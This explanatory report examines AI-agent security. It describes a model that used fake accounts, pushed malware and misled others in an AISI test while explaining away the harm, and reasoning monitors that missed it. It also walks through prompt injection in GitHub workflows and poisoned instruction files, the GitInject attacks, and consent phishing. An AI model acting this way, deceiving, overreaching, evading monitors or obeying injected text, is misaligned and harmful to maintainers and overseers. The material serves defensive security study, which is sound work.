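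The explanation most favourable to Mythos 5 is that it thought the people were characters in the exercise. In August AISI called the evidence mixed, because in its written reasoning the agent sometimes treated its surroundings as real and sometimes as part of the test. AISI researchers then investigated by running Mythos 5 and other models through simulated copies of the original test (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*). Mythos 5 frequently reasoned that the people it was targeting were simulated, and gave invalid reasons for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people.

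That second result counts heavily against the favourable explanation. If the model had attacked because it believed nobody was real, the attacks should have stopped in the situations where it acknowledged real victims. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar results in models from other providers, though Mythos 5 was the most extreme.

Anthropic had reached much the same view about a separate incident, in which Mythos 5 published a malicious Python package during another hacking test. In September, Anthropic (2026) described replaying that run from chosen points while changing the evidence the model saw. With stronger evidence that its environment was real, the model admitted more readily that it might do harm, but its actions hardly changed. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning, meaning that the model interpreted evidence in whatever way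 let it continue the task. The company had said in July that its models attacked real systems because they believed the systems were simulated, and it now regrets relying on the models' own statements.

Biased reasoning also makes it harder to monitor agents by reading their reasoning. Anthropic tested monitors of this kind on the Python package incident and found that they would have missed it, because they believed the model's claim that everything was simulated. Monitors that could block actions as they happened caught the behaviour reliably.

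### Replies and later reviews

Anthropic first responded to the AISI incident by saying that it was working with AISI and would investigate. OpenAI promised to review how outside organisations test its models. Anthropic published its assessment on 23 October, the same day as AISI's. Arghire (2026) reports in *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* that Anthropic found severe overreach and dishonesty.

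This was harsher than Anthropic's judgement in September on the Python package and three other incidents. Anthropic had then taken some comfort that no model had tried to coordinate with other agents or conceal what it had done, but agents at AISI did both. However, Risky Bulletin's *Meta's AI joins Anthropic and OpenAI in the hacky-hacky* says the technical report shows that Mythos 5 sometimes held back from more extensive hacking.

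Newer models seem to behave better, but it is hard to know how much better. In one of Anthropic's September simulations, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took such actions roughly 30% of the time. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that their environment was simulated. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic disagree on whether the improvement comes from better training or from the models' awareness of being tested. If it comes from awareness, it might disappear outside a test.

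An outside review could help to settle this. In August AISI said it intended to have METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, investigate the incident, and that the two were still working out the scope. METR does not appear to have published a review. Its separate agreement with Anthropic covers the Python package and the three other incidents from September. So far, the body that ran the test and the company that made the model have carried out the main investigations of the AISI incident.

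### The xz backdoor

People had used fake accounts to pressure a software maintainer before. The best-known case is xz Utils, a free compression tool found on most Linux systems, which a single volunteer maintained for years. In 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan began sending the project useful fixes. In 2022 other accounts, with little or no history elsewhere, complained on the project's mailing list that the volunteer was too slow and urged him to share control. Jia Tan became a maintainer and in early 2024 released two versions containing a backdoor, a hidden way into machines that accept remote logins.

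Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, noticed that logins on a test machine were taking about half a second too long. He traced the delay to xz and published a warning in March 2024, before the backdoor had reached most stable versions of Linux. Nobody has publicly established who Jia Tan was. The campaign began well before language models could have run one like it, so people almost certainly ran it.

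The agent at AISI used mostly old methods. Like Jia Tan, it offered real fixes as cover, and in both cases extra accounts made one party's wishes look like the view of several people. Both attacks targeted a volunteer's willingness to trust helpful strangers, and in both an outsider raised the alarm more or less by luck.

In the xz case, however, the fake accounts pushed to change who held authority. Once Jia Tan was a maintainer, the backdoor needed nobody else's approval. The agent wanted approval for one change from a maintainer who had never heard of it and could easily refuse. The agent was also far less careful. It picked the wrong target and kept arguing after Demir had exposed the malware, whereas the xz backdoor went unnoticed through two releases.

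The July 2026 attempt was new in that no person had chosen the victim, written the personas or decided to lie. The agent also worked much faster than Jia Tan, who spent more than two years earning trust in the xz campaign. It researched its targets, wrote the code, invented the people and argued their case in about 34 hours. It also tried to recruit the maintainer's own AI assistant, a kind of target that hardly existed when the xz campaign began. Piergiorgio Ladisa, a supply-chain security researcher, told Reuters that autonomous agents could greatly increase the scale of such attempts.

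An agent that needs a day and a half can try this on many more projects than an attacker who needs two years, so it can fail at most of them and still succeed at some. Maintainers can still protect themselves from an agent working this quickly by giving authority only to contributors with a long record of good work. That precaution did not stop Jia Tan, and it would not stop an agent that could keep doing useful work under a persona for months.

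## Why do pipeline bots act on a stranger's request?

The agent that attacked myNetwork needed a maintainer to accept its change, and the maintainer refused. But many workflows run before any maintainer has read the request. They can run with the project's authority even when a stranger sets them off, and the checks mostly don't verify whether that stranger is allowed to cause the action.

### From a stranger's text to the project's authority

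The chain of events begins when someone opens an issue or submits a pull request. GitHub records which account wrote the text, but the writer doesn't need any role in the project, because the project has invited the public to contribute.

The new issue or pull request then starts any workflow that lists it as a trigger. GitHub's *Triggering a workflow* explains that a project can narrow the trigger, for example to pull requests that change certain files. These filters don't check who caused the event. The workflow also receives the details of the event, including any text the stranger wrote.

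When a GitHub workflow uses its own token to do something, the resulting event usually doesn't start another workflow. This rule keeps a pipeline from triggering itself in an endless loop. Programs with other kinds of token can still start workflows, and the rule doesn't establish whether they have a legitimate reason to interact with the project.

Since April 2021, GitHub has required a maintainer to approve workflow runs triggered by a first-time contributor's pull request (GitHub, 2021). GitHub's *Approving workflow runs from forks* tells maintainers to inspect the proposed changes first, especially any to the workflow files. This approval applies to pull requests, so a workflow that sorts new issues starts without it.

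How much authority a workflow gets depends largely on whose code GitHub expects it to run. GitHub's *Utilisation sécurisée de pull_request_target* compares two triggers. With the ordinary pull-request trigger, the workflow file comes from the stranger's version of the project, so GitHub supplies a read-only token and withholds the project's other secrets. With pull_request_target, the workflow file comes from the project's own main version, so GitHub assumes that only trusted code will run and supplies a token that can write, along with access to secrets.

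That assumption fails if the workflow fetches the stranger's code and runs it. GitHub (2026) calls pull_request_target one of its most commonly misused triggers. Since June 2026, GitHub's standard component for fetching code has blocked the common forms of this mistake.

Text can cause the same trouble if a workflow runs it as code. Nagli (2026), in *Wiz Red Agent Finds Its Way Into Snowflake’s Internal Jira*, describes a public project of the data company Snowflake in which an issue's title could become part of a script's commands. A change that GitHub's AI coding assistant, Copilot, had helped to write introduced the flaw on 18 June 2026. Five days later, Red Agent, an autonomous research agent built by the security company Wiz, found the flaw and used it to reach data in Snowflake's internal issue tracker. It was working under Snowflake's vulnerability reporting programme, and Wiz says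 no human intervened. Snowflake fixed the flaw the same day and concluded from its logs that nobody else had used it.

Snowflake's engineers could fix their workflow by keeping the title separate from the commands. That fix doesn't work when the workflow passes the title to an AI agent, because the agent can't reliably keep the two apart. GitHub assumes that only trusted code will run, but even if every line belongs to the project, a stranger's words can still change what the agent does, so running only trusted code no longer makes the workflow safe.

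### The bot-name flaw in Claude Code's GitHub Action

One precaution is to let only trusted people start the agent. Anthropic built such a check into its Claude Code GitHub Action, a ready-made component that runs its coding agent inside a workflow. Only people with write access, who could already change the code themselves, were supposed to be able to start the agent. The check mattered because, as *Poisoning Claude Code* (RyotaK, 2026) explains, the agent could by default read and change a project's code, issues, pull requests and workflow files.

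For most accounts, the component looked up the requester's permissions on the project. If the account's name marked it as a bot, the component skipped the lookup and let the request through. Such accounts belong to GitHub Apps, programs that act on GitHub under their own names. The check was based on the assumption that a project's administrators had installed any app that made a request.

Anyone can register an app and install it on their own project, and the app can then open an issue on any other public project, just as a person can. So a stranger's app could pass the check even though the target project had never granted it any permissions. The name showed only that the account was a bot, but the component took it as proof that the bot had permission.

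The component had a second check, which confirmed that the requester was human, but it ran only in the mode where the agent responds to a mention, not in the mode where it carries out a task written into the workflow in advance. According to a comment in the code, the check was meant to prevent loops triggered by bots, which may explain why Anthropic had not applied it in both modes as a security measure. Administrators had little reason to suspect a gap, because according to the November 2025 version of Anthropic's *Security*, the component's security guide, bots could not start the component by default.

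RyotaK, a researcher at GMO Flatt Security, showed in his own test projects that a stranger could follow this bypass with prompt injection, make the agent reveal credentials, and gain write access. Anthropic ran the component on the component's own code, so an attacker could have altered the component and reached other projects that used it. The Hacker News reports no public sign that anyone used this route against a live target.

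RyotaK reported the bypass on 12 January 2026, and Anthropic fixed it four days later by refusing apps in both modes unless a project allows them. The day after the fix, RyotaK reported related weaknesses in how projects configured the component. Anthropic made several rounds of repairs to these from February to April, and RyotaK found ways around some of them.

Anthropic rated the vulnerabilities 7.8 out of 10, or high severity, under version 4.0 of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System. The score reflects how easily someone could exploit a flaw and how much damage would follow, not how likely an attack was.

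A name can help a system find the right entry in a project's records, but the permission has to come from the entry itself. The system also has to find the right entry, and in one case that involved no AI agent, it didn't. Four public projects run by AWS, Amazon's cloud business, kept lists of the account numbers that could start a build, but their pipelines approved any account whose number contained a listed one. Wiz's *CodeBreach* describes how the company's researchers acquired a bot account with such a number and took administrator control of one project, a software kit that AWS's web console uses.

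Wiz reported the problem on 25 August 2025. AWS's *Unanchored ACCOUNT_ID webhook filters for CodeBuild* (2026) says that the company corrected the filters within 48 hours and that its logs show no other use of the flaw. The AWS projects had correctly decided who could start a build, but their pipelines applied that decision to the wrong account.

### Text that enters after the check

Even a perfect caller check establishes only who started the agent. The agent may then read text written by many other people, or text that has changed since the check.

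One weakness in RyotaK's second report was in an example workflow that Anthropic had published for sorting new issues, which many projects had copied. The workflow had the caller check switched off because most people who report bugs don't have write access. Anthropic warned in its documentation that this setting was risky and advised using it only where the agent had very limited permissions, such as permission to label issues. But that permission also allowed editing other people's issues. A stranger who obtained it could change a trusted user's request after it had started a second, more powerful workflow but before the agent read it. The agent would then treat the stranger's words as the trusted user's.

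Anthropic responded by making the component ignore text edited after the triggering event. In August 2026, the security company CodeAnt AI reported that the component could use the wrong cut-off time. It checked permission against the original event but could take the cut-off time from a later event of the same type, even one that somebody else had caused (Jha, *How a Triage User Injects Into a Claude Code Action Write Run*). A collaborator who was not allowed to start the agent could therefore add text to a run that a maintainer had authorised.

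Anthropic rated this flaw 7.5, and on 24 August Jha could not yet confirm a fixed version. It is harder to exploit than the bot-name flaw because the attacker must already have a minor role in the project and act at the right moment, and the project must use a particular kind of trigger. In Jha's demonstration, the maintainer asked the agent to copy a value from the discussion into a file, and the agent copied the value that the attacker had supplied. The agent was obeying the maintainer, so a filter that looks for hostile instructions would have found none.

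Microsoft also found a gap in how the component protected secrets. Anthropic had kept them from the tool that runs commands but not from the tool that reads files, so a misled agent could still get at them. Microsoft reported this on 29 April 2026, and Anthropic fixed it on 5 May. Microsoft had started looking after it saw prompt injection attempts in public projects that used agents from several vendors. RyotaK, who has reported around 50 ways to bypass Claude Code's permission system, advises projects not to let people without write access start the agent. That would be safer, but the agent could then no longer sort strangers' issues automatically, which is what many projects want it for.

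Removing an agent's ability to change things gives limited protection, because the agent can still disclose what it reads. GitHub's system for running agents in pipelines is called Agentic Workflows. Levi's *GitLost* describes how an issue in an organisation's public project could lead such an agent to disclose data from the organisation's private projects. GitHub released the system for general use in November 2026 with read-only access as the default, but InfoQ's *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (2026) notes that the protections don't cover workflows that a project gives direct permission to write.

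### How common are these flaws?

All of these cases come from researchers who examined a few components closely. A broader survey, published by Wang and colleagues in May 2026, counts cases of what they call agentic workflow injection, in which an outsider's text reaches an agent in a workflow and influences what happens under the workflow's authority. They distinguish two patterns.

In the prompt-to-agent pattern, the outsider's text enters the agent's instructions, and the agent misuses its own tools, for example by editing a file. In the prompt-to-script pattern, a later script acts on the model's answer, so the model needs no tools of its own.

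An example workflow that Google published for its Gemini agent fitted the second pattern. The agent read a batch of issues and returned a list of issue numbers with a label for each, and a script then applied the labels. The workflow checked that the labels were valid but not that the numbers belonged to issues in the batch, so one malicious issue could cause the script to relabel a different issue or pull request. Google has since corrected the example, which more than 100 other workflows had adopted in some form.

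Wang and colleagues wrote a program that traces the path of outside text through a workflow file without running the workflow. They applied it to 13,392 AI-assisted workflows from 10,792 projects.

| Finding | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Workflows with a path from outside text to an agent's instructions or a later script | 881 | 6.6% of all workflows |
| Reported by the program because no effective guard blocked the path | 519 | 3.9% of all workflows |
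| Confirmed as exploitable | 496 | 95.6% of reports; 3.7% of all workflows |
| Previously unknown | 343 | 69% of confirmed cases |
| Prompt-to-agent pattern | 103 | 21% of confirmed cases |
| Prompt-to-script pattern | 419 | 84% of confirmed cases |

Twenty-six cases showed both patterns. The 153 confirmed cases that other people had already reported are in some ways more discouraging than the new ones, because the projects had not fixed them.

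The researchers read each reported workflow and called it "exploitable" if they judged that an outsider could misuse it. They assumed the outsider could write issues, comments and pull requests but could not change the project's settings or workflow files. The study did not measure how often a model would follow the hostile text. The program treats a model's answer as under the outsider's influence once any outside text has entered the prompt. A well-trained model might resist many of these attempts, and some of the workflows may not run.

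The disclosure figures suggest that many of the affected projects were inactive. Wang and colleagues prioritised 187 of the 343 new cases because the project had at least one star (a user's bookmark) or a record of a successful workflow run. The other 156 had neither. Of the 187, 102 were in projects that offered no private way to report a vulnerability, so the researchers formally reported only the other 85. They heard back about 26, and maintainers accepted or fixed 24 of those. This is good evidence that those 24 were real flaws, but most of the 496 still depend on the researchers' judgement.

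The possible damage also varies. In 79% of confirmed cases, the outsider could influence a change on GitHub, which might be a new release or just a label or comment. In 62%, the path led to running commands or tools, which is usually more serious.

### Who should check the caller?

The share of all workflows, 3.7%, is low partly because most of them had no path for the program to trace. Among the 881 that did, 59% had no effective guard. Guards built into components protected 335 of the 881, while guards that projects had written themselves protected only 56, including 29 that had both kinds. Wang and colleagues did not count an instruction telling the model to ignore injected text as a guard, since the model reads that instruction alongside the injected text.

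Only 21 of the 1,033 components in the study (2.0%) let projects control who may call them. The two most widely used of these had few confirmed cases. Anthropic's had 13 among the 5,212 workflows that used it (0.2%), and OpenAI's had 14 among 492 (2.8%). GitHub's ai-inference, which had no such control, had 393 among 795 (49%).

Caller control probably explains part of this gap, but the components also do different jobs. GitHub's component only returns text, so projects often pass that text to a script, where the study found most of the flaws. Unsafe code also spread because projects copied a GitHub template that summarised new issues and put the summary into a command unsafely. GitHub corrected the template in late February 2026, but 93 of the workflows that the program reported still used the old version.

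Anthropic's low rate may also be partly due to the way the program counts. It traces text that the workflow file passes along, such as an issue's title or body, but not text that the agent fetches later. Wang and colleagues recommend giving the agent only an issue's number and letting it fetch the text through restricted commands. But the workflow that RyotaK used to demonstrate the bot-name flaw passed only the number, and the agent still fetched the issue and followed the hostile instructions in it.

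The true number of workflows that a stranger can influence could therefore be well above 496, even if some of the 496 would fail in practice. The count would not include the bot-name flaw, because the study excluded faults in the components' own code. The program also could not trace instructions that an agent picks up from the project's files, such as a configuration file that a pull request has changed.

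## How can a changed configuration file redirect an automated system?

A configuration file contains settings or instructions that a program reads before it starts work, so people don't have to repeat them on every run. The program applies the file because of its name and location, on the assumption that someone in charge of the project put it there. But a file can be in the right place before any maintainer has accepted it, and an accepted file may refer to something that has since changed.

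### Deployment files and movable version labels

A deployment tool works from a description of the result its owner wants. In the calendar project, a file might state which version of the program should run on the project's server. The tool compares the file with the server and, when the two differ, changes the server to match without waiting for a separate order. Anyone who can change the file can therefore change what the server runs. If the tool installs whichever version is listed as the latest in a registry, a store of finished software packages, then anyone who can change the registry can also change what the server runs.

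A workflow file has similar power over a pipeline. GitHub limits what a stranger's version of the file can do until a maintainer accepts the pull request. After that, any line the maintainer overlooked can run with the project's own authority. GitHub (2026) announced plans in March to move some of this control out of workflow files. Central policies would determine who can start a workflow, and projects could tie a secret to one workflow so that a modified version would not receive it.

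A workflow's behaviour can also change while its file stays the same. Many workflows borrow components from other projects and specify the version by a tag, a label such as "v1" that points to one saved state of the code. The component's maintainer can move the tag to different code. GitHub looks up the tag each time a workflow runs, so a malicious change can reach every workflow that uses the tag the next time it runs. Attackers have exploited this, for example with the component tj-actions/changed-files in 2025. A workflow can instead name a commit hash, a long identifier calculated from the saved code and its history, which always refers to the same code.

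*Mutating the "Immutable"* (2026), a large study of altered tags, finds that people disagree about what a tag means. A maintainer may use it to mean "the latest compatible version", and some official guidance has encouraged maintainers to move tags for that reason. A user may take the same tag for a fixed release. Even so, 93.7% of the 382 workflows in *An Empirical Study of Complexity, Heterogeneity, and Compliance of GitHub Actions Workflows* (2025) used at least one tag, and only 6.3% used at least one commit hash.

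Hashes also have a drawback, because users who rely on them don't get fixes automatically. When Anthropic fixed a flaw in its Claude Code component, users on a movable label got the fix automatically, while users of a fixed version had to update, according to the GitHub Advisory Database's *GHSA-8q5r-mmjf-575q* (2026). A hash also locks only the component it names, which may fetch other components by label. GitHub (2025) lets administrators reject any workflow that uses a component without a full hash, and its 2026 plans include a list that would lock the indirect components as well.

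### Instruction files for coding agents

Coding agents read a different kind of configuration file, written mostly in ordinary prose. *Agent READMEs* (2025) describes files such as CLAUDE.md for Claude Code and AGENTS.md for Codex, in which developers record how a project is organised, how to test it and which coding conventions it follows. This saves them from explaining the same rules in every session.

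How much weight a model gives an instruction file depends on the harness, the software that surrounds the model and assembles its input. To defend against prompt injection, developers train models to give system prompts and users' messages priority over text that a tool returns, such as a web page. In *What's in Your Agent's Context?*, Li, Cui and colleagues (2026) examined 12 harnesses and found that they commonly load instruction files automatically and rank them above tool output, in some cases at the highest level. A model may therefore treat a sentence as information in a source file but as an instruction in AGENTS.md.

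The harnesses also differ in where they look for these files. Claude Code and Codex start in the folder where the user launched them and work up to the top of the project, while Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, also searches the folders below. If a maintainer asks such an agent to review a pull request, a file deep inside the request can become part of the agent's instructions, even if the maintainer never accepts it. Li and colleagues demonstrated attacks on all 12 harnesses in their tests. They report that the makers of some, including Codex and Gemini CLI, have released new versions to reduce the risk.

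An instruction file can mislead an agent even if nobody has tampered with it. In *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, Xu and Wu (2026) built 40 small Python projects in which the instruction file prescribed one convention and all the existing code followed another. They asked Claude Code (running Claude Sonnet 5.5) and Codex (running GPT-6 Sol) to add a feature to each project. The agents followed the file in 90.1% of their choices and the code in 4.2%.

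Claude Code reported the conflict in 79 of 80 runs, but in those runs it still followed the file in 86% of its choices. Codex rarely mentioned the conflict. In 20 of its 80 runs, it rewrote working code to match the file, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of those 20. A developer who reads Claude Code's reply could correct the file, but in an unattended pipeline there may be no one to read it.

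Xu and Wu then added one sentence to the user's own instruction file, giving existing code priority over documentation. The share of choices that followed the code rose to 91.4%, although the outdated file had not changed. This supports their explanation that the agent had followed the outdated file because the harness delivered it as an instruction. Following such a file over the code isn't always a mistake, since a team may write down a new convention before converting its old code. The added sentence would do little against an attacker's instruction that doesn't contradict any code, such as telling a reviewer to ignore part of a change.

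Some harnesses screen instruction files before loading them. Hermes, one of eleven coding agents whose source code *Harness Engineering* (2026) examines, scans each file for known patterns of prompt injection and blocks the whole file if it finds any. But a hostile instruction can look just like ordinary project guidance. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) proposes a stricter design that treats AGENTS.md, the README and the source code as untrusted, and keeps a separate record of what each session may do. An agent could then learn a project's conventions from AGENTS.md without gaining permissions from it.

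### When does trusting a folder include a stranger's changes?

Many agents ask the user whether to trust a project's folder before loading its configuration, but an automated pipeline has no user to ask. The GitHub Advisory Database's *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026) reports that Gemini CLI used to trust the folder automatically when it ran unattended, even if the folder contained a stranger's pull request. Settings in that folder could make the pipeline's machine run the stranger's code. Google gave the flaw the maximum severity score of 10 and changed the program in April 2026 so that it trusts a folder only when explicitly told to.

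Under the new rule, each project must decide whether to trust the folder. A workflow that reviews strangers' pull requests may still need settings from it, and in that case Google advises hardening the workflow before granting trust. A maintainer who grants trust without hardening the workflow would restore much of the original risk.

Anthropic's Claude Code GitHub Action, which also had the bot-name flaw, had a similar problem. The Action fetched the pull request's version of the project and read a file there that listed outside tools for the agent to start. According to the CVE Program's *CVE-2026-47751* (2026), once a trusted user or an automatic trigger had started the agent, a stranger could use that file to run code and steal the workflow's secrets. The Action now restores this file and the agent's settings folder from the project's own version before the agent runs.

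Anthropic has taken a different position on Claude Code when a developer runs it on their own computer. In a reply that Immersive Labs' *Claude Code RCE Vulnerability* (2026) reproduces, the company wrote that trusting a folder covers its configuration and any branches the user later checks out there. It called this "working as designed" and compared it to how Microsoft's code editor, VS Code, handles trust.

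Deciding only once whether to trust a folder is convenient and avoids training people to click through warnings. But if the calendar project's maintainer trusted the folder in January, that decision would also cover a stranger's branch that the maintainer opened in June to check whether it was safe. Anthropic's fix for the pipeline separates the project's configuration from the stranger's, while its rule for the desktop relies on the developer to check the files before opening the branch.

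### GitInject's live attacks

These advisories show that particular products had flaws, but they don't compare a changed configuration file with other ways of misleading an agent. *GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, first published June 2026, later revised) makes that comparison in real GitHub workflows.

For each test, their software creates a temporary project on GitHub, installs a workflow and submits a hostile issue or pull request. GitHub runs the workflow as it would for anyone else. The software then inspects the result, for example by checking whether a secret has appeared in a public comment, and deletes the project. When the attack was meant to make a reviewer overlook a flaw, a language model judged the review and the researchers checked every verdict by hand. They used only their own projects and accounts.

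The study covers eleven attacks on workflows from four providers, built around Claude, Codex, Gemini and Cline. Cline is a coding agent that ran on OpenAI's models in these tests. Not every attack suited every workflow, so there were 23 scenarios. The table shows how many of these worked against at least one of the models tested.

| Aim of the attack | Claude | Codex | Gemini | Cline | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
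| Steal a credential | 1 of 3 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 4 | 0 of 1 | 5 of 10 |
| Make a reviewer approve or overlook a flaw | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | – | 5 of 6 |
| Discover private projects | 0 of 1 | – | 0 of 1 | 1 of 1 | 1 of 3 |
| Run up the owner's AI bill | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 | 4 of 4 |
| All | 3 of 7 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 8 | 2 of 3 | 15 of 23 |

Every provider failed at least one scenario that the researchers rated as high severity. The table is less useful for ranking providers, because one weak model is enough for a provider to count as failing. Two of the five attacks that succeeded against Codex worked only on GPT-4o mini, a small and old model. The attacks meant to run up the owner's bill succeeded against every provider but did little damage each time. On Claude, a pull request that made the agent write at length cost the owner $1.11, and one that the agent refused still cost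 $0.32.

### Text in a pull request and text in a configuration file

Isbarov and colleagues put hostile instructions either in the description of an issue or pull request, which the agent reads as part of its task, or in an instruction file that the pull request added, such as CLAUDE.md or GEMINI.md. The workflow fetched that file along with the rest of the proposed change, and the harness loaded it as if the project's owner had written it. The table counts the successful attacks against each model, excluding attacks on the owner's bill and attacks on Cline.

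| Model | Text in an issue or pull request | Instruction file |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |

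Six of the nine models resisted every attack in the text of an issue or pull request, but seven followed both hostile instruction files. Because the two sets of attacks differed, the researchers also tested identical instructions in a file and in a pull request's text. Among the seven susceptible models, the instructions worked only in the file in 10 of 14 comparisons and in both places in the other four.

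In one attack, a pull request added a security feature with a subtle weakness, plus a CLAUDE.md file that placed that type of weakness outside the review's scope. The attack needed no stolen credential or command-line access. Claude spotted the weakness when the file was absent but reported only minor points when it was present. A maintainer would have received a normal-looking review without the important finding, an omission that is harder to notice than a leaked password.

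To test whether the results depended on exact wording, the researchers had a model write ten paraphrases of each of two attacks and tried them on Claude Sonnet 4.5. All 20 attempts through the instruction file worked, but none of the 20 through the pull request's text did. The same two attacks also worked through the file on GitLab, another code host, and on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models.

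On Hugging Face, an attack through the text of a pull request also stole a token in all five runs, although it had failed on the other two platforms. Isbarov and colleagues suspect that the agent there did not separate the contributor's text from the operator's instructions, but they did not test this. If they are right, a model's resistance to hostile text depends partly on how the harness presents that text.

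Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 resisted both instruction files, so better models may help. But Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most capable of the three Google models tested, followed both. Xu and Wu's later experiment suggests that newer models still defer heavily to instruction files, although the files in that experiment contained nothing hostile, which made obeying them more defensible.

The study covers only fully automated workflows, in which the agent starts as soon as a stranger submits something. Requiring a maintainer to approve each run would block these attacks until someone gave approval. The researchers also switched Google's workflow from its ordinary trigger to pull_request_target, so that the workflow would have secrets to steal. Google documents this option with a security warning. The Gemini results therefore come from a riskier setup than the one Google publishes. GitHub scheduled a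 default block on pull_request_target in public projects from 2 December 2026.

The researchers ran each scenario only five times per model. All five runs agreed in every GitHub case, but by the researchers' calculation, five failed attempts are consistent with an attack that works up to 43% of the time. An attacker who could keep submitting pull requests might therefore succeed even where the table shows no successes. The providers have also had time to respond since the researchers disclosed the flaws. The only countermeasures that stopped every attack in Isbarov and colleagues' tests did so by refusing automatic reviews to outsiders.

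### Why did simulated tests miss most of the attacks that worked?

Researchers often study prompt injection in simulators, which give a model imitation tools and record how it uses them. This is cheap and harms nobody. Isbarov and colleagues ran ten pipeline attacks in three well-known simulators, AgentDojo, InjecAgent and ToolEmu, and compared the results with live runs. They tested each attack with five models and two tasks, for a total of 100 combinations. All three simulators could handle 69 of these, each of which also had a matching live result.

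Of the 69 channels, 14 worked in live runs. The best simulator missed ten of those 14 (71.4%), and the worst missed all of them.

Six of the ten attacks depended on something that exists only in a real pipeline, such as a credential that the workflow leaves on the machine when it fetches the project's code. A model in a simulator might obey the attacker and look for the credential, but the imitation tool returns nothing, so the simulator records the attack as a failure. Another example is an instruction file that a real harness loads with the owner's authority. A simulator without that loading step can't show the effect of that authority.

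Two of the other attacks produced the opposite error. The simulators could report a false success because they lacked a real pipeline's barriers, which hid the secret from the agent's commands or blocked the connection that would have sent it out. The last two attacks were controls that the simulators could represent properly.

The researchers nearly made a mistake of this kind. Claude Sonnet 4.5 suggested an attack that would use misleading error messages to make an agent move a release label to unreviewed code. The attack worked in all five live runs from the project owner's account. When the researchers repeated it from an outsider's account, the workflow never started, because for requests from an outsider's copy of the project, GitHub leaves out a piece of information that the workflow requires. They dropped the attack from their results. Even a live test can mislead if the account used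 for the attack has permissions that an outsider would not have.

The miss rates don't measure how often simulations fail in general. Isbarov and colleagues chose attacks that depend on the machinery of a real pipeline, and AgentDojo wasn't designed to reproduce that machinery. Fourteen successful attacks are also very few. Even if they were a random sample, ten misses would be consistent with a true miss rate anywhere from about 45% to 88%.

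The live results also changed between versions of the paper. An earlier version reported 80 live successes among the 100 combinations, of which AgentDojo missed 71%. Removing 31 combinations alone could not reduce 80 successes to 14, so the researchers must also have rerun or reclassified some live tests. The explanation for the misses is more reliable than the percentages because it follows from what the simulators leave out.

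A low attack success rate in a simulator is therefore weak evidence that a deployed agent is safe. It may show that the model resists hostile text in the places where the simulator puts it. But the deployed agent also has a harness that may turn the same text into an instruction, and it runs on a machine that may hold credentials the simulator didn't include. Simulators could catch some of the attacks they miss by recording when the model tries to obey, even if the attempt fails. They would still need to copy how each harness finds and ranks its files, and vendors keep changing how this works.

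Simulation is still useful for finding attacks worth testing. A live GitInject run usually takes one to two minutes, while a local imitation of the agent's prompt takes less than five seconds, so Isbarov and colleagues developed some attacks locally before confirming them on GitHub. A developer could test defences the same way, but would need live runs from an account with only a stranger's permissions before claiming that the whole pipeline is safe.

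## How does a malicious consent request turn into access?

In consent phishing, the attacker persuades someone to create a new credential and hand it over, whereas an attacker who targets a pipeline tries to misuse or steal one that the project already holds. Every page the person sees along the way may be genuine.

### Where the deception enters

When the calendar project's maintainer connects an outside application to draft release notes, the code host checks who the maintainer is and which registered application sent the request before the consent request appears, but it doesn't check whether the application will really draft release notes. The maintainer has to judge that from little more than a name and a list of permissions.

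Datadog Security Labs' *CoPhish* (2025) describes the usual attack on Entra ID, Microsoft's sign-in system for organisations. The attacker registers an application that asks for access to a user's data, then lures the user to its consent request. The user signs in on Microsoft's real page and agrees. A token then goes to an address the attacker controls, and the attacker can use it to read the user's data or send email in the user's name.

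The system is working as designed at this point, but it relies on people knowing who is making the request they agree to, and in this case the person didn't. The standard advice against phishing is to check the address of the login page, which doesn't help when the page is real. Microsoft's *Protect against consent phishing* advises users not to treat an application's name or web address as proof that the application is authentic.

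### CoPhish, a chatbot on Microsoft's own domain

In October 2025, Datadog's researchers demonstrated how a chatbot could make a malicious consent request more convincing. They used Copilot Studio, a Microsoft service for building chatbots, which Microsoft calls agents. A builder can publish a chatbot on a demonstration page that has a Microsoft address and looks much like Microsoft's own Copilot assistants. But the builder decides what the chatbot does, including where its login button leads.

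In the demonstration, the button led to a consent request for an application the researchers controlled. Once the user agreed and finished signing in, the chatbot sent the user's token to an outside server. It sent the token from Microsoft's machines, so the user's web traffic showed no connection to that server. The user could keep chatting as normal.

Datadog Security Labs reported CoPhish as a technique and reported no victims, although SC Media called it a "campaign". The technique involved very little AI. The chatbot followed fixed steps set by its builder, and it mainly gave the attacker a trusted address and a plausible reason to ask for a login.

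Datadog found that two groups were still exposed. Ordinary users could approve access to their email and notes for an application registered inside their own organisation, so an attacker who already controlled one account there could target other users there. Administrators who manage applications could approve any permission to act on their behalf, even for an application from outside, so an attacker could target them without already having access to the organisation.

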